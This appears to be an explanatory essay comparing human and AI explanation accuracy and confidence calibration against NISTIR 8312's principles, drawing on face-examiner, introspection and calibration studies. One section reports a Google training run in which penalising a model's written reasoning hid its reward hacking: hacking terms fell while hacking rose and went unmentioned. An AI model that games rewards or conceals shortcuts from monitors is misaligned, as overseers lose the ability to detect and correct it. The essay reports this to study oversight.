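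Each witness also made only one identification. The results therefore support trusting a confident witness over a hesitant one, but they do not directly show that any one person, like the loan officer in the example, is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

### Confidence among face specialists

Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in professionals. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, they analysed the answers of 57 forensic face examiners and 13 super-recognizers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces and, in this study, had no forensic training. Three of the four authors also wrote NISTIR 8312. Hahn and colleagues posted a preprint in August 2021, a month before NIST published the report, but the report does not cite it.

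Each specialist had up to three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs, using any tools they liked. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), with 0 meaning the evidence supported neither conclusion. Hahn and colleagues measured confidence as the distance from zero, so −3 and +3 both counted as fully confident.

More confident specialists tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.29 for examiners and 0.54 for super-recognizers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that ranking people by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. People who found the task harder overall also tended to be less accurate.

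These comparisons between people show that an examiner with high average confidence is likely to be better than one with low average confidence, but an examiner who fits this pattern could still be as sure of her mistakes as of her correct answers. Hahn and colleagues did examine individual pairs, and found that specialists were less confident about those they rated as harder. In that analysis, the researchers deliberately did not consider whether the answers were right. The link between confidence and accuracy may also be partly built in, because both measures come from the same ratings. A specialist who rated every pair 0 would automatically have no confidence and an accuracy score no better than guessing.

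Examiners and super-recognizers did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they used the scale differently. Examiners used the whole scale and most often answered −2 or +2, whereas super-recognizers preferred −3 and +3 and avoided the midpoint. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also reports that super-recognizers tend to make more high-confidence errors than examiners. A police force that acted only on ratings of 3 would therefore apply a laxer standard to super-recognizers than to examiners.

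### Declining to answer

The Knowledge Limits principle requires withholding doubtful answers. To do this, a person needs to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, and to know how confident she should be before answering.

Suppose the loan officer from the example earns one point for each right decision, loses two for each wrong one and scores nothing for a file she passes on. If her chance of being right is *p*, deciding gains her *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. She is at least 70% confident in every answer, so she decides all ten files and scores 6 − 8 = −2 points. Passing on the four doubtful ones would earn her 6. She is less confident on the files she gets wrong, but she takes the percentages at face value. A manager who knew her record could fix this by telling her to pass on any file where her confidence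 is below 80%.

Hardly any of this evidence measures whether people would decline to answer when they don't know. NISTIR 8312 says it will consider whether people "know when to report that they do not know an answer", but the research it describes covers estimates of ability, confidence in answers already given, and noticing one's own errors. Noticing an error after answering is too late to satisfy the principle. The lineups did let witnesses say that the robber was not present, but that differs from saying "I don't know" because it is a claim about the lineup, which a witness can make confidently and get wrong.

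The closest thing to declining to answer is the midpoint of the scale that Hahn and colleagues used. An examiner who answers 0 hasn't said whether two photographs show the same person, and examiners were willing to give that answer. But the accuracy score treats a 0 much like a random guess, so it gives no credit for caution, and nobody knows whether the examiners would have judged those pairs wrongly. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) give some reason for optimism. They point out that witnesses can give a vague answer or a precise one, as well as indicate how certain they are. For example, a witness who can't be sure of a man's face can leave it out and say only that he was tall.

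The principle also requires a system to stay within the conditions it was designed for, and none of these experiments tested whether people recognise a task they are not qualified to do. Testing whether they withhold doubtful answers would be easier. Researchers could let loan officers pass difficult files to a colleague for a small penalty, then ask them to decide those files anyway. If the officers made many more mistakes on those files than on the ones they kept, that would show they know when not to answer.

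## What the human comparison implies for AI explanations

In NISTIR 8312, Phillips and colleagues write that people have only a limited ability to meet the four principles, and that this "provides a benchmark with which to compare AI systems". They add that parts of some AI systems may meet society's expectations better than people do, and that a person and a machine working together may explain better than either alone. They do not say that an AI system is good enough once its explanations match a person's.

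NISTIR 8312 also doesn't supply a benchmark in the usual sense of a score on a task. Some of the tests it surveys for machines resemble the human experiments. To check an explanation of an image classifier, for example, researchers delete the pixels the explanation marks as important and see whether the classifier's confidence in its answer drops, much as Rice, Phillips and O'Toole covered parts of photographs. But the report doesn't test any AI system on the human tasks, so a bank can't use it to learn whether its program explains refusals better or worse than its loan officers do.

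The suggestion about teams has the least support. Phillips and colleagues base it on evidence that people and machines can make highly accurate decisions together, but this evidence doesn't cover explanations. A joint explanation would also have to cover how much the person relied on the machine, and the person could be wrong about that too. For example, a loan officer might mistakenly say that she glanced at the program's score but based her decision on the missed payments.

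### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions face an "unrealistically high standard", possibly because critics overestimate how transparent people are. They want AI systems to justify decisions as people do, by citing beliefs and goals. On this view, a bank's program could report that it refused a loan because it expected the applicant to miss repayments, without having to describe its internal calculations.

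Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill disputes only the second. Hill argues that people can accept opaque human judgment because human minds are fairly uniform and their workings are stable and comparatively safe, whereas AI systems differ widely from one another, change quickly and might reach a harmful decision in a way no person would. Hill's examples include new, better hidden forms of racial discrimination and an AI that turns the universe into paper clips.

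This is a good reply to anyone who uses Section 8 to argue for a lower standard. Evidence that people confabulate supports the first premise, but it can't establish what people should accept from a machine. Hill's argument is less persuasive for simple systems. A credit program with a dozen known inputs, which the bank has tested for discrimination, may be more predictable than the staff it replaces. If danger and unpredictability justify the higher standard, the standard should vary with them, and some machines will need less explanation than others.

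There are also more practical reasons to ask a machine for a fuller explanation than we ask of people. Suppose a formatting error makes a bank's program misread the income of everyone with a hyphenated surname. "I expected her to default" would be a fair summary of the program's conclusion about a rejected applicant, but it would not help an engineer find the error. An employer may also examine a program more closely than a loan officer's mind, because the program has no right to privacy.

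Peters (2022) disputes the first premise in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. When people give a reason, they tend to commit themselves to acting on it, partly because others will criticise them if they don't. A loan officer who says she refused someone over missed payments will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant who has missed payments. Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments as evidence. People who had defended a face they had not chosen later chose it. In a similar study of political opinions, the shift in people's views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

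Peters contrasts this with a common design in which one program makes the decision and a second program explains it. Suppose the first predicts reoffending from ethnicity and the second wrongly attributes the prediction to age. Because the explanation doesn't affect the first program, it will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who gave the same false reason might start to rely on age.

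But that would not make the officer's original explanation true. A refused applicant who wants to know what happened benefits from the officer's later consistency only if she applies again. The contrast is also weaker for a chatbot that explains its own answers, since its stated reasons remain in the conversation and can affect what it writes next.

According to Peters, Zerilli later proposed a more definite test, under which AI explanations should let people predict a system's decisions at least as well as human explanations let them predict a person's. That test requires a human baseline, but Peters knew of no study that had made this comparison.

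Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask less of human experts because they overestimate how well they understand those experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes their experiments. Participants read about a person or an algorithm that assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, looked for disease in a scan or picked a job candidate from a video interview. They said they understood the person's process better. When participants first had to explain how the decision would work, their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but more for the person, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

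Two further experiments suggest that people assume a human expert thinks as they do. When participants were told that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When they were asked to think about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm did not have this effect.

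Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may be harmful to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people. As Young points out, this depends on showing that the algorithms are more accurate. The experiments are also compatible with the opposite remedy, in which people who only think they understand judges and doctors start asking them for better explanations.

### Whether language models can report what drives their choices

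Researchers have since given large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tests that resemble the human ones. The tests most closely resemble the studies by Morris and colleagues, in which people reported fairly accurately how much each attribute of a home had influenced their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which Morris also worked on, applied a similar method to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

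Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth. Every option had five attributes, and a random weight from −100 to +100 set how much the character cared about each. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

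They then fitted weights to the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The fitted and reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to generate, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

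Plunkett and colleagues call this similar to human accuracy, for which their best figure is about 0.80. Morris and colleagues' averages ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes, so the trained models did better than people at one task and worse at another. Neither comparison is fair. The people described their own tastes, had to keep track of nine attributes and received no training in reporting them. The models imitated invented characters, had five attributes to keep track of and reached their best scores after studying 50 correct reports.

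Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran the test on models whose internals they could inspect. The largest model they tested from Qwen3, a family that anyone can download, learned to report accurately long after it learned to choose well. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports bore little relation to its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but not to report accurately. These results clearly illustrate the distinction in NISTIR 8312 between decision accuracy and explanation accuracy.

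Atkinson and colleagues also measured which parts of each network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In 32 models that reported accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 would mean they were identical. In 32 models that chose well but reported inaccurately, the average was 0.08. An auditor might eventually use this measure to judge whether a model's explanation is trustworthy without already knowing the true reason, which nobody can do with a loan officer. So far, the method has worked only on preferences that researchers planted.

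Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that current experiments show models monitoring their own internal states. They note that Plunkett and colleagues' models may have stored knowledge of their preferences, as a renter may know she hates small homes without observing herself choose one. They also re-examined experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it can tell. Four models often reported tampering when the researchers had only given them a misleading prompt, which suggests they were detecting something unusual rather than the tampering itself.

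A correct explanation satisfies the Explanation Accuracy principle whether it comes from introspection or stored knowledge. The source could matter after a bank updates its model, though, because an explanation drawn from stored knowledge might describe preferences the model no longer has.

### When training changes what a model reports

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Google found that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can hide the shortcuts. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

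*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

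A bank would make the same mistake if it disciplined loan officers for writing that an applicant's accent had bothered them. They would stop writing it, and the bank would not know whether accents still affected their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew the weights they had planted in the models, so they could train the models to report those weights accurately. Without that knowledge, a developer can only reward explanations that look right.

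### Comparing confidence on the same questions

People and models are easier to compare on confidence, since both can answer a question and rate their confidence in the answer. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, asked 87 people 20 general knowledge questions about Japan and ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions 87 times. Each question came in three formats, and every answer included a confidence rating from 0 to 100%.

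| Format | People: correct | People: confidence | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four choices | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Open-ended | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people but overconfident by 8 to 15 percentage points, while people's average confidence was within 4 points of their accuracy in every format. People's confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than GPT-4's did.

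The comparison was not quite equal. People answered the open-ended version first and then saw the same questions with possible answers, so they could carry hints from one format to the next, while GPT-4 answered each question afresh. The 87 GPT-4 runs measure how much one model's answers vary rather than how much AI systems differ. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

Other chatbots have done better. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people and two chatbots to predict American football results. People got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT was also close, with 66.4% right and an estimate of 67.1%, but Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. Across the wider set of studies, people and chatbots differed most clearly in how they judged their performance after a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots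 Remain Overconfident* gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers and get 15. They typically lower their estimate to about 16 afterwards, but the chatbots did not seem able to make this adjustment.

Overconfidence depends on both the model and the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. In one task, models guessed how long someone would live and estimated the chance that the guess was right to within a given number of years. The researchers checked these estimates against official life tables. Models built to reason at length were 53.5% confident and scored 54.2%, while the other models were 66.5%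 confident and scored 52.8%. However, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that long reasoning can make a model's self-assessment worse even while improving its answers.

A model can also seem to know its limits when it has only learned which questions are hard for everyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) compared 20 leading models to test whether the more confident of two models was also more likely to succeed. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. A loan officer with the same weakness would know that fraud cases are difficult, but not that she is worse at them than her colleague. She could still hand off some difficult files, but she would judge poorly which ones her colleague should take.

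### What a fair human baseline would need

NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI but sets no human score that an AI explanation should reach. It says that managing the risks of systems meant to augment or replace human decisions requires some baseline for comparison, and that this is hard to systematise because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

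Using the same questions is not enough to produce such a score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models and a human the same 200 questions in the same format, but the human baseline was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Individuals vary too much for one person to provide a baseline, as the studies of homes and films found.

To compare explanations, researchers could give a bank's program and a group of its loan officers the same few hundred applications. They would need to know what caused each decision, which is simple for the program because they can rerun it. For the officers, the researchers could randomly vary details such as income, debts and postcode across the files, then fit weights to each officer's decisions. The program and the officers would then report how much each detail had mattered, and the researchers would score their reports with the same formula.

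If the researchers asked only about income and debts, they would recreate the conditions in which people are most accurate. They should also ask about details that ought not to matter, such as a photograph or a foreign-sounding name, because applicants have most reason to doubt explanations about these. They should prepare the program and the officers equally. If the program's developers train it on examples of accurate reports, the officers should get feedback on the accuracy of their own.

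The same files could supply the comparison that Peters found missing. Other people would read the explanations and predict how the officer or the program would decide the next ten applications. This would test whether the explanations are both understandable and useful, and measure whether AI explanations meet Zerilli's requirement that they do no worse than human ones.

Even then, the number would not determine which standard to apply. Suppose the officers' reports correlated 0.6 with their fitted weights and the program's correlated 0.7. Someone who wants AI to match people would be satisfied. Hill could still object if the program's remaining errors hid a kind of discrimination that no loan officer would have thought of.
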